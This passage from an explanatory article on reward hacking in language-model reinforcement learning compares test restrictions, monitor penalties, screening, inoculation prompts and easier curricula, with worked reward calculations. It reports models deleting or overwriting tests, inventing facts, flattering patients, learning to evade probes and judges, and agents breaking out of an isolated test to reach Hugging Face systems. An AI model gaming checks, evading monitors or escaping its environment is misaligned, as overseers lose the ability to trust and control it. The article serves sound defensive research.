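|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the rule correctly and updates the test | 6 | pass | fail | pass |
| Changes nothing | 3 | pass | pass | fail |
| Breaks the discount and deletes the failing tests | 3 | pass | fail | fail |
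| Breaks the discount and leaves the tests | 4 | fail | fail | fail |
| **Hack share** | | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Making the tests read-only gives a worse outcome than no restriction. It stops the three agents that delete tests, but also rejects all six solutions, so the only accepted rollouts are those that did nothing. If every failure gets the same reward, doing nothing has an advantage of +2.08 and the correct change has −0.48, so training would teach the agent to leave the program unchanged.

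A narrower restriction could allow edits only to the test for £100 orders. But if a test of printed receipts also expects the old total, the correct change will still fail that test. The agent could also replace the test it is allowed to edit with one that always passes.

Grading with the developer's updated tests corrects the reward for the program, but it doesn't reward the agent for updating the tests, because an agent that fixes the discount and deletes the old test would also pass. To reward this work, the grader can run the agent's tests on several programs. A correct program should pass, while the old program and others with deliberate errors should fail. This would catch an agent that deleted the £100 test, because the old program would still pass. The method takes more preparation, and the agent's tests may still miss errors that aren't in any of the prepared programs.

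*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to a test file as reward hacking, in line with the rules its agents were given, so its rates include some episodes that ended in a correct answer. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent working on the web framework Django acknowledged that it must not modify the tests, then created a new test file to run. Writing a small test is a normal way to investigate a bug, but a new file left in the test folder could affect the grade. Grading in a fresh environment without that file would remove this risk while still letting the agent write tests.

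### Loopholes that designers miss

Restrictions block only the exploits that developers anticipate, and developers miss many. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single run, even though the team had audited its training environments beforehand. One public environment listed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the official solution in the project's history. A separate audit, described in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, found working exploits in more than 15 per cent of the tasks in five public benchmarks.

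Designers don't have to foresee every exploit. Blocking all sites except an approved list also blocks sites nobody had considered, and changes to files that a separate grader doesn't collect don't affect the grade. Developers can also search for the exploits that remain, though this makes restriction ongoing work. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers used a "hack agent" to probe the prepared coding environments for leaks, tightened the restrictions, and ran the agent again.

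### When the search moves elsewhere

Closing one exploit may lead the model to another. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown-Code, the model could still change the target number if the test file were locked. The remaining exploit may then be reinforced more strongly, because fewer other responses in its group would succeed.

Such a search can extend to another company's systems, as it did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model in an environment isolated from its own systems and the public internet. The agents unexpectedly began communicating through an internal service, and eventually broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before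 Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had earlier closed the route the agents were using to communicate and believed the problem was solved, but two days later they were using a different route.

OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyberattacks for this test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary coding agents would do the same. But it shows that a capable model may attack the barrier itself, so isolation also needs monitoring.

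Restricting actions still helps if models move to another exploit that is harder to find or use. The fall from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers all six of its exploit categories, so the models didn't simply switch from one to another. Even at 0.8 per cent, exploits would be common enough for training to reinforce. Kunvar Thaman, who wrote the paper, expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, unless evaluators keep improving their defences.

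### From restricted training to open deployment

A model trained without web access or the ability to edit tests may later be given both. It may be worse at using them because it has had no practice. It may also misuse them, because training that makes an exploit impossible gives the model no experience of choosing not to use it.

Blocking an action doesn't necessarily train a model to stop attempting it. If an agent tries to download the official fix, is blocked, and then solves the problem honestly, GRPO reinforces the attempted download along with the solution, because both get the same advantage. The model could keep attempting such downloads after training, and they could succeed once the block is gone. Penalizing the attempt would discourage it, provided the developer could distinguish it from a legitimate search.

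Developers can reduce the mismatch by blocking only actions that would be cheating on the task. An agent that will need documentation could search a copy that omits the official fix, and one that will maintain tests could edit them freely while a separate process grades the result. Before release, the developer could also run the trained model without the restrictions and record how often it tries the old exploits. A low hack share in the restricted environment doesn't show that the model would avoid those exploits elsewhere, because they don't work there.

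## Penalising and filtering detected exploits

A developer who can't block an exploit in advance can still penalise or screen out rollouts where a monitor detects it. The model explores freely, and the monitor checks each rollout before the policy update. A penalty lowers a flagged rollout's reward but keeps the rollout in its group. Screening removes the rollout from the group, so it affects neither the group's average reward nor the update.

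Wong and colleagues compared the two methods on their LeetCode problems, where a response can overwrite the function that runs the tests. Their standard penalty is 3.0, the same as the reward for passing, so a caught exploit keeps only the 0.5 for compiling, the same as an honest attempt that fails. The table shows one response in a group of sixteen whose other fifteen programs all compile but fail.

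| Response | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that the monitor misses | 3.5 | +3.87 | +3.87 |
| Exploit that the monitor flags | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest failure flagged by mistake | −2.5 | −3.87 | 0 |
| Correct program flagged by mistake | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

On a problem this hard, the penalty discourages a flagged exploit no more than screening does, and it severely punishes an honest failure that the monitor flags by mistake. The penalty discourages exploits only when another program in the group passes. If four of the other fifteen programs were correct, a flagged exploit would have an advantage of −0.58 with the penalty and still 0 with screening.

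### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong and colleagues built two tasks besides the coding one. They trained Qwen3-4B on all three with its written reasoning switched off, so the monitors judged only the final response. They ran each set-up ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

| Task | What earns reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Compiling (0.5) and passing the tests (3.0) | Overwriting the test function |
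| Medical chat | Matching a physician's answer (1.0), or agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion (0.5) | Agreeing with the patient even when the patient is wrong |
| Biography | The number of facts (counted double), the share that are true, and the quality of the writing | Inventing facts |

In the medical task, each patient's message ends with a leading question that suggests a diagnosis, and half of the suggestions are right. A model that always agreed would earn 1.0 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the rest, or 0.75 on average. A model that knew the right answers would earn 1.0, but before training, Qwen3-4B matched the physician on only about a quarter of the training questions, so it would have earned roughly 0.25 by answering independently.

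The researchers tested two realistic monitors. One was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it processes a response. They trained it on outside examples of related behaviour, such as deception for the coding task and sycophancy for the medical one. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, a much larger model that scored each response from 0 to 10. Its instructions described reward hacking in general terms without mentioning the loophole.

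They also simulated monitors by flipping a random 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the true labels. Because these errors are random, the model can't learn which exploits a simulated monitor will miss.

### What an exploit earns on average

Whether an exploit pays depends on how often the monitor catches it and how often honest work succeeds. Suppose the monitor flags a share *r* of exploits and a share *f* of honest programs, and an honest program passes with probability *s*. With the standard penalty of 3.0, and if every program compiles, the average rewards are

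exploit = 3.5 − 3*r*

honest attempt = 0.5 + 3*s* − 3*f*

Honest attempts in the coding task succeeded about 35 per cent of the time when exploits began to spread. With a 90 per cent accurate monitor, an exploit therefore earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.80. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling plus 1.05 for its chance of passing, minus 0.30 for false alarms, or 1.25. (Wong and colleagues describe the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, but their figure of about 1.25 requires them to fall on all honest attempts. Penalising only correct ones would give about 1.45.)

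The table shows the results of applying the same formulas to the other monitors, using the error rates that the researchers measured for the judge and the probe before training.

| Monitor | Exploits flagged | Honest programs flagged | Exploit earns | Honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
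| Simulated, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

By this calculation, a simulated monitor has to be right more than 82.5 per cent of the time for honest work to earn more reward than hacking. The measured results agree in direction, since more accurate simulated monitors led to less hacking and better programs.

But the calculation does not explain why, in the experiments, the simulated monitor with 70 per cent accuracy did at least as well as both the judge and the probe, at suppressing exploits and at preserving performance. An exploit should earn 0.75 more than an honest attempt with that simulated monitor and almost the same as one with the judge, so the judge should have protected the model better. Wong and colleagues attribute the result to the pattern in the real monitors' errors, because a model trained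 against a monitor can learn to evade it. The table's figures for the judge and the probe describe only the start of training.

The results of an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, *Steering RL Training* (2025), also differ from the calculation. It used the same coding loophole, with three runs per set-up and 200 steps instead of 400. Only one run with a penalty ended with a hacking rate above 20 per cent, and its monitor was 90 per cent accurate. None of the three runs with a 70 per cent accurate monitor did, although the formulas favour exploits at that accuracy. With so few runs, that could be chance. Before training, only 0.09 per cent of the model's responses were exploits or attempts, so a noisy penalty may have delayed their spread beyond the end of these short runs.

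The run in which reward hacking did break out shows why an exploit can spread even when honest attempts earn more on average. By about step 100, exploits made up around 20 per cent of rollouts and earned an average of 0.8, while ordinary failures earned 0.5. When a hard problem's group contains no correct programs, the exploits score highest and training reinforces them. With this monitor, exploits earn more on average than honest attempts on any problem that the model solves less than one time in five.

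A larger penalty could prevent this. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4.0 would lower an exploit's average reward to 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.10, below that of an ordinary failure. In general the penalty has to exceed 3/*r*, where *r* is the fraction of exploits the monitor catches. This threshold is about 3.3 at 90 per cent and 4.3 at 70 per cent. A larger penalty also takes more reward away from honest work that the monitor flags by mistake.

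### Results with real monitors

With the standard penalty, most coding runs still ended in hacking, whether the monitor was the judge or the probe. Wong and colleagues then tested the trained models on problems without the loophole. Models trained with the judge did slightly better than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe did slightly worse. Both did much worse than models trained without the loophole.

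A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it would be during training. Qwen3 235B and another judge, GLM 5.1, each flagged about 67 per cent of exploits in the initial test, with false-alarm rates of about 4 per cent. Yet models trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy as training went on. Letting a judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

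Monitors did better when their designers already knew the exploit. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on exploits from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, no hacking broke out. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new data orders, but there the model showed signs of learning to evade it.

This may explain why real monitors looked better in *Steering RL Training*. Its probe was trained on models that already used exploits, and the instructions for its judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, described overwriting the evaluation function. Penalising what the probe flagged kept hacking at 0 per cent, even though the probe was only 80 per cent accurate during training. The judge was right only about half the time but caught 85 to 95 per cent of exploits, so penalising what it flagged still gave some protection, though coding performance fell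 considerably. A developer who knows an exploit this well could often make it impossible instead of penalising it.

The strength of the penalty also mattered. Wong and colleagues measured the size of the monitor's penalties relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Hacking was less frequent in runs where the penalties were relatively larger, with a correlation of −0.65. Small or rarely applied penalties did not prevent hacking.

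But too strong a penalty could ruin training. In one set-up, the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing. Four in ten of those runs collapsed, with the model producing almost no correct programs. Nearly every response received some penalty, so avoiding the monitor became more important than solving the problem. Such collapses were rare across the study, occurring in 12 of 670 runs.

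### Improving the monitors

Wong and colleagues used these findings to improve the monitors for the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the threshold for flagging a response so the monitors missed fewer exploits, and replaced some hard prompts with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge, and used the probe to screen responses instead of penalising them. The table compares hacking rates with those of unmonitored models.

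| Task and monitor | Original settings | Improved settings |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | no reduction | down 22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | some reduction | down 23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | no reduction | down about 9 points |
| Biography, judge | no reduction | down 86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The judge did not measurably reduce performance, and the probe reduced it by 1.2 points. That loss is surprisingly small, because at its new threshold the probe flagged 48 per cent of honest responses in a test set, up from 10 per cent, as well as 75 per cent of exploits, up from 18 per cent. Even with almost half of the honest responses discarded, the model apparently had enough left to learn from.

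The biography results show why performance scores need careful interpretation. Without a monitor, the model wrote at least 14 checkable claims per biography on average, and the opening of the person's Wikipedia article supported about 11 per cent of them. With the improved judge, it wrote about six, of which 32 per cent were supported. The researchers measure performance by adding scores for detail, correctness and quality, then adjusting for overly simple prose. This total fell from 1.46 to 1.25 with the judge, mainly because the model had stopped inventing details.

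Comparison with a model trained on the original reward, which didn't count detail double, gives a better measure of the lost capability. That model wrote a similar number of claims, and 49 per cent of them had support. The judge therefore stopped the padding but didn't fully restore the accuracy that training on a sound reward would have produced.

The biography probe failed because the exploits changed. It caught 68 per cent of hallucinations in the data used to prepare it, but only about 30 per cent of the exploits that emerged during training. Screening and easier prompts made its results slightly worse, so these measures do not help every monitor.

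Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without reducing performance. The medical judge came closest, but they had set its threshold using examples from the task itself.

*Steering RL Training* reported more encouraging results. With perfect labels, penalties kept hacking near 0 per cent and screening kept it at 0.9 per cent. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, an improvement the researchers did not expect and could not explain. The result suggests that steering with perfect labels need not reduce capability, but developers don't have perfect labels for most real tasks.

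### Choosing between screening and penalties

Screening gives the model less information about what the monitor detects, so it should create less pressure to evade the monitor. Wong and colleagues found no sign of learned evasion when screening with probes, although exploits that the probe missed from the start could still spread. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

Screening also seems to interfere less with learning the task. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained with screening scored 2.3 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3) than those trained with penalties from equally accurate monitors. When the monitor flags a legitimate response by mistake, screening only discards the rollout, while a penalty teaches the model to avoid whatever the response contained.

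Screening has the disadvantage that it never teaches the model that an exploit is bad. In the longer experiments, 4 of 10 coding runs ended in hacking even though screening used perfect labels to remove every exploit. The labels did not cover failed attempts at the exploit, or correct programs that also overwrote the test function, so both stayed in training.

Suppose a group contains thirteen failures, two exploits, and one correct program that also overwrites the test function. Screening removes the two exploits, and the correct program gets an advantage of +3.61 among the remaining fourteen. The update reinforces the overwriting along with the solution. The model then also overwrites the test function on problems it can't solve, where doing so is an exploit. Screening never discourages the overwriting, whereas a penalty would in groups where other programs pass.

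No such breakout occurred with perfect labels in the earlier benchmark, but it had only three screening runs, each half as long as those in the later study. If each run had a 40 per cent chance of hacking, there would be about a 22 per cent chance that none of the three would hack. The two studies are therefore consistent, and the one with longer runs is the better guide.

Screening can also fail when a monitor raises frequent false alarms. If it misses ten exploits in a batch of 256 but removes 150 other rollouts, the exploits' share of the remaining data rises from 4 to 9 per cent. In one screening run in *Steering RL Training*, the probe eventually removed more than half of all rollouts, and the few exploits it missed then spread quickly. Across all the paper's monitors, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs but only one penalty run.

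When training penalises detected exploits, the monitor can get worse at detecting them even if the run shows no hacking. Wong and colleagues describe a run in which a probe penalty prevented hacking completely. The probe caught 89 per cent of exploits in a test set before the run, but only 48 per cent afterwards. If the model had discovered an exploit later in training, the probe might have missed it.

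A second judge kept out of training is only a partial safeguard. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy dropped by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in those runs dropped by 30 to 34 per cent. Audits by people, or by a check that works differently, would give a more independent measure.

The choice between a penalty and screening therefore depends on the monitor. A penalty is better if the model can't fool the check, for instance because it compares files before and after. The penalty should then be large enough that a caught exploit earns less than an honest failure. Screening suits monitors that use probes, provided the developer also removes failed attempts and correct responses that contain the forbidden step. For judges, there is little reason in the evidence to prefer screening, and a more capable judge seems to matter more than how its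 verdict affects the reward.

### Penalties, prompts and clean data compared

In the Wong experiments, the model rarely or never used the coding exploit before training. Khalifa and colleagues tested mitigations on a model that already tended to cheat. This was the Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned exploits from its fine-tuning data and went on to hack the puzzle Countdown-Code 96 per cent of the time.

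| Mitigation | Hacking rate | True reward (share of puzzles solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 | below 20%, lower with larger penalties | recovers and keeps rising |
| Milder prompt against cheating | below 20%, falls faster than with penalties | levels off near 0.40 |
| Stricter prompt against cheating | below 20%, falls faster than with penalties | drops to zero |
| Asking for the exploit during training | below 20% once the request is removed | drops early, then partly recovers |
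| Removing exploits from the fine-tuning data | near zero throughout | about 0.78, the highest |

All the mitigations reduced hacking, so a developer who measured only that would have had little reason to avoid the stricter prompt. The stricter prompt told the model not to modify the test file, override the check or use tricks, and said that any attempt would invalidate its solution. The milder one told it to leave the test alone and concentrate on the arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues don't explain why the stricter wording stopped the model from solving puzzles. It may have conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which asked the model to return edited versions of both files, including the test.

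The penalties were milder than Wong and colleagues' in that a caught exploit still scored higher than a failure. An honest solution scored 1, an exploit scored 1 minus the penalty, and a failure scored 0. With a penalty of 0.25, an exploit was guaranteed 0.75, so an honest attempt had a higher expected score only if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.75, that threshold fell to 25 per cent, which helps explain why larger penalties worked better. The weak penalties probably worked at all because the model could learn to solve most of these puzzles, so many groups contained an honest solution that scored higher than the exploit.

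Detection was also easier than in the LeetCode task. Every exploit of this puzzle changes a file, so comparing files catches every case. The results show what a penalty can do with a nearly perfect monitor, and a judge that has to interpret the response would probably do worse.

The benefit extended to exploits that the file comparison could not have detected. On HumanEval, models cheated by writing expected answers into their programs. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38 per cent without a penalty to 15 per cent with the largest one. On a set of LeetCode problems, it fell from 14 to 3 per cent. Training against one exploit apparently made the model less likely to use others, whereas training that rewarded the exploit had had the opposite effect.

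Cleaning the fine-tuning data gave the best result on both measures. The developer has to check whether each example is actually correct, but only once, before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a penalty needs a check on every rollout. Khalifa and colleagues recommend cleaning the data where such a check is feasible and using penalties otherwise. Clean data can't prevent a model from discovering an exploit on its own, as Qwen2.5-3B did on the same puzzle, so a developer may need both clean data and penalties.

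### Asking for the exploit during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model to use the exploit during training, rather than forbidding it, and removes that instruction before the model goes into use. This is meant to teach the model to cheat only when asked, rather than in general.

In Countdown-Code, the added sentences explained that the model could override the check so that it always returned True. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B exploited the loophole in nearly 100 per cent of their responses by the end of training when the prompt included these sentences, and almost never when it didn't.

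Under this method, the model learns nothing about how to solve the puzzle from a group in which every rollout uses the exploit. This may be why the true reward dropped early in training and recovered only partly, even though the model stopped cheating once the request was gone.

*Steering RL Training* found inoculation much less reliable on LeetCode problems. The researchers tried several prompts, ranging from a plain statement that passing the tests was the only objective to a full explanation of the loophole. Some trained models rarely cheated without the prompt, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt combined the plain statement with the explanation, but it reduced coding performance the most.

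The starting models may explain part of the difference. The Countdown-Code models had already learned the exploit from their fine-tuning data and could follow the request at once. The LeetCode model almost never used the exploit before training and had to learn it during the run, with or without an explicit request. A model that learns the exploit under a vague prompt may not learn to distinguish cheating when asked from cheating on that kind of problem.

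Inoculation also leaves the exploit in the model, so a user who restores the request, or writes something similar by chance, may get the behaviour back. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used the method for a narrower purpose, to stop reward hacking from leading to other kinds of misbehaviour. According to *Steering RL Training*, they did not examine how much the model still hacked, or how well it performed, once the prompt was removed.

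### Monitoring without changing the reward

A developer can also use a monitor only to alert people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the company's layered internal system for detecting misalignment and unauthorised behaviour by agents. Activation probes and a reviewing model come first, followed by an investigative agent and further automated investigation. People then respond to the findings, aiming to intervene before an incident escalates.

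OpenAI also treats the risk of teaching agents to evade their monitors as a design problem for this system. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) includes monitoring during training among the company's ways of measuring alignment, alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial audits. A monitor that the model has learned to evade would be much less useful for that purpose.

If a monitor's verdict isn't part of the reward, evading the monitor doesn't increase a rollout's reward. The verdict affects training only when someone stops the run, repairs the environment or discards a checkpoint. This still creates some pressure towards evasion, because a developer who keeps restarting runs until the monitor finds nothing may eventually select a model that the monitor can't read. But the pressure is much weaker than it would be if every flagged rollout were penalised.

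The drawback is that exploits keep earning full reward until someone acts. The unmonitored LeetCode runs in *Steering RL Training* took around three hours, and the model discovered the loophole and began hacking within about 80 to 100 steps. If a team had reviewed alerts once a day, training would have finished before they checked, and the model would already have been exploiting the loophole in 79 per cent of its responses. For runs this short, the monitor would need to pause training automatically.

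## Making intended solutions easier to find first

Monitors act only after the model has produced an exploit. A developer can act earlier by making intended solutions common before exploits become common. To do this, the developer can remove exploits from the fine-tuning data, train on easier problems, change the order of problems, or widen exploration only where it is likely to help.

### How honest success weakens an exploit

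Suppose a share *s* of the rollouts in a group pass and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is *s* and the standard deviation is √(*s*(1 − *s*)), so each passing rollout has an advantage of

(1 − *s*) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)) = √((1 − *s*)/*s*)

The table applies this to a group of sixteen that contains one exploit.

| Honest solutions in the group | Exploit's advantage | Honest solutions' combined advantage |
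|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 5.20 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| 11 | 0.58 | 6.35 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

Honest solutions reduce how strongly training reinforces an exploit, but training still reinforces it because the exploit earns more than the group's average reward until every rollout passes.

How often the model produces each response matters too. In the simplest model of training, each response has its own logit, which changes on average in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. Suppose the model exploits an easier and a harder problem 1 per cent of the time each, and honestly solves the easier one 40 per cent of the time and the harder one 0.1 per cent. In groups of sixteen, exploits and honest solutions both have an average advantage of about 1.15 on the easier problem and 3.7 on the harder one. Training on the easier problem raises the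 exploit's logit by 0.012 and the honest solution's by 0.46. Training on the harder one raises the exploit's by 0.037 and the honest solution's by only 0.004. An exploit that works on every problem, such as overwriting run_tests(), is reinforced across the whole training set, so it gains most when the model can't yet solve much of the set.

Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for part of the effect. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called Dr.GRPO that omits the division, so a passing rollout has an advantage of 1 − *s*. A lone exploit gets 0.94, and one that shares its group with seven honest solutions gets 0.50. The ratio between the two falls from almost four to less than two. Jiang, Li and colleagues chose the variant for its accuracy and shorter responses, and did not examine its effect on hacking.

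### Training on easier problems

Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty with three training sets of 992 LeetCode problems, all with the run_tests() loophole. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 20 per cent of the hard set, 38 per cent of the medium set and 49 per cent of the easy set. The test problems were the same for all three.

Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. If difficulty made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. But runs with probes and judges showed the same trend. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easy set, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Models trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems.

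The researchers extended the easy-set runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether easier problems had only delayed hacking. Hacking and performance hardly changed, which suggests that honest solutions had become established in the clean runs. This evidence would be weaker if the learning rate, which falls over a standard run, stayed low during the extra steps.

Awarding partial credit for each test passed also gives an exploit more competition. In a group with one exploit and fifteen failing programs, seven of which pass half the tests, partial credit lowers the exploit's advantage from 3.87 to 2.36. When Wong and colleagues tried this, early exploits did get smaller advantages, but the model did not discover its first exploit any later, and about as many runs ended in hacking. Hacking took slightly longer to spread, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reducing the exploit's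 advantage this much was apparently not enough without more full solutions.

Easier data should help most when an honest answer earns a higher reward than the exploit. In the medical task, agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns a reward of 0.5 and the right answer earns 1. If eight of sixteen responses agree with the patient, agreeing has an advantage of +1 when the other eight are wrong in some other way, and −1 when they are right. The easier medical questions raised the model's starting accuracy from 25 to 56 per cent and contributed to the fall in hacking seen with the improved monitors.

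In the biography task, by contrast, replacing the 500 hardest of 1,496 subjects didn't help the probe. Under the flawed reward, biographies full of invented detail averaged 2.42, while those from a model trained on the original reward would have scored at most about 1.8. Honest writing earned less reward even when the model knew the subject well.

### Easy problems first or throughout

Finding honest solutions first doesn't help for long if the model still can't solve many of its problems. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems with hints that leaked the answer. Some hints stated the answer directly, and others took one, two or three steps to work out. The model took longer to exploit the more complicated hints, but its reward approached the maximum with every type of hint.

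The order of the training problems also affects how early hacking begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 training runs, most with the run_tests() loophole, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. It defines onset as the first step at which half of the rollouts hack, and it counts a program that weakens the tests as a hack even if the program is correct. Putting easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders did. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct rollouts compete with an exploit.

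This is consistent with the results of Wong and colleagues, who replaced hard problems and shuffled the rest, so easy problems appeared throughout training. An easy-first order keeps every hard problem and fills the last batches with them. A developer who wants to use honest solutions to suppress exploits should therefore include some solvable problems in every batch.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva built a simulator to find better orders. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws outcomes at random, then updates the probabilities for all problems using rules fitted to real runs. Using data from ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the median onset for eight new set-ups on the larger model with an average error of 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for estimates from five real runs of each set-up.

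The researchers then used the simulator to choose four orders from a hand-made collection. In real training, hacking onset came 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orders. Accuracy without hacking was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms, for example a rise from 20 to about 21 per cent. They measured accuracy before onset, so the model had nearly twice as long to learn under the chosen orders. The small gain may come mostly from the extra training, but it didn't require removing hard problems.

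Their data also include a measurement that the earlier experiments on narrower sampling lacked. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 could make hacking start sooner, which supports the premise that smaller groups of rollouts delay exploits. But the larger groups also increased the total number of rollouts per step, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from group size alone.

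### What easier data costs

Removing hard problems could limit how much a model's reasoning improves. The difficulty experiment can't show whether it does, because it compares runs with the loophole open. The easy set's 4-point lead may reflect only the damage that hacking did on the hard set. A fair test would compare training on each set with the loophole closed.

Models seem to learn most from problems of middling difficulty. In a group of sixteen rollouts, the combined advantage of those that pass is 16√(*s*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the fraction that pass. This is 8 when half pass and 3.87 when only one does. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) reports that gradually moving GRPO training towards harder problems helped until the hardest level, which consistently reduced test performance. Up to a point, then, the problems that models learn most from are also those on which exploits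 have less influence on training.

Starting with easier problems can improve performance on hard ones. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on a word task, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever the model's performance passed 70 per cent. It learned faster than a model trained on all lengths from the start, and did better even on the longest words. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which learning to solve easier problems helps a model solve slightly harder ones, but progress stalls where the gap in difficulty is too large. Without hard problems in the training set, the model would eventually have nothing left to learn from it.

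The effect of removing a hard problem therefore depends on how often the model can solve it honestly. If the model never does, only an exploit can earn a reward, so removing the problem doesn't directly reduce honest learning for now. Removing a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts can lose some of that learning. In a 400-step LeetCode run, each problem gets about 100 rollouts, which gives the model a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one honest solution. That solution would probably be the only success in its group and get the largest possible advantage.

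Before training, a developer could sample each problem many times and temporarily set aside those for which the model finds no honest solution. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva took 1,024 samples per problem for their main environment. That many samples would almost certainly include a solution that the model produces with a probability of 1 in 100, and would include one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 about 64 per cent of the time. The check for honest solutions has to reject exploits, or the developer will keep problems that the model can pass only by cheating.

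### Exploring at selected words

Another approach keeps the hard problems but widens exploration selectively, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus applies to every word. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus of 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40, and the model spread its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a model gives two sensible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 100,000 others. The entropy of this distribution is 2.05, and the unlikely tokens contribute 1.38 of that. Giving those tokens more probability is therefore the easiest way to increase the entropy bonus.

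SIREN, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, limits the bonus in three ways:

- A top-p mask keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, it would keep the two sensible tokens and calculate an entropy of 0.64 from them alone.
- A peak-entropy mask applies the bonus only at the most uncertain positions in each response.
- A target replaces the instruction to maximise entropy. Training penalises the squared difference between the current masked entropy and its value at the start.

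The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. In a majority vote, the model answers each problem several times and its most common answer is scored.

| Method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus (0.001) | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| SIREN without the top-p mask | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| SIREN without the peak-entropy mask | 48.9 | 44.0 |
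| SIREN without the target | 44.3 | 30.6 |

SIREN raised the majority-vote score by 5.9 points over Dr.GRPO, but the single-answer score by only 1.9. The gains were smaller on a smaller Qwen model and on Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME 2024, some other methods solved slightly more problems than SIREN within 256 attempts.

The masks separate words by plausibility, not by whether they belong to a solution or an exploit. The line that redefines run_tests() consists of ordinary code, so the top-p mask would not necessarily exclude it. If an exploit depends on a very unlikely token, the mask would withhold the bonus from that token, but also from an equally unlikely step in an honest solution.

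### Exploring on hard problems

Other methods vary exploration by problem. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, first trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on easy and hard mathematics problems. Increasing the entropy bonus raised accuracy on the hard set and lowered it on the easy one, but at a bonus of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both.

Their method, Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), sets the bonus for each problem from *g*, the share of its rollouts that pass:

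weight = α × max(0, ρ − *g*)/ρ

Here ρ is the pass rate at or above which a problem gets no bonus. With ρ = 0.2, a problem with no passing rollouts gets the full weight α, one with a pass rate of 10 per cent gets half, and one at 20 per cent or above gets none. After each step, the program raises α if overall entropy is below 40 per cent of its starting value and lowers α if entropy is above that level.

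| Model | GRPO, one attempt | AER, one attempt | GRPO, 32 attempts | AER, 32 attempts |
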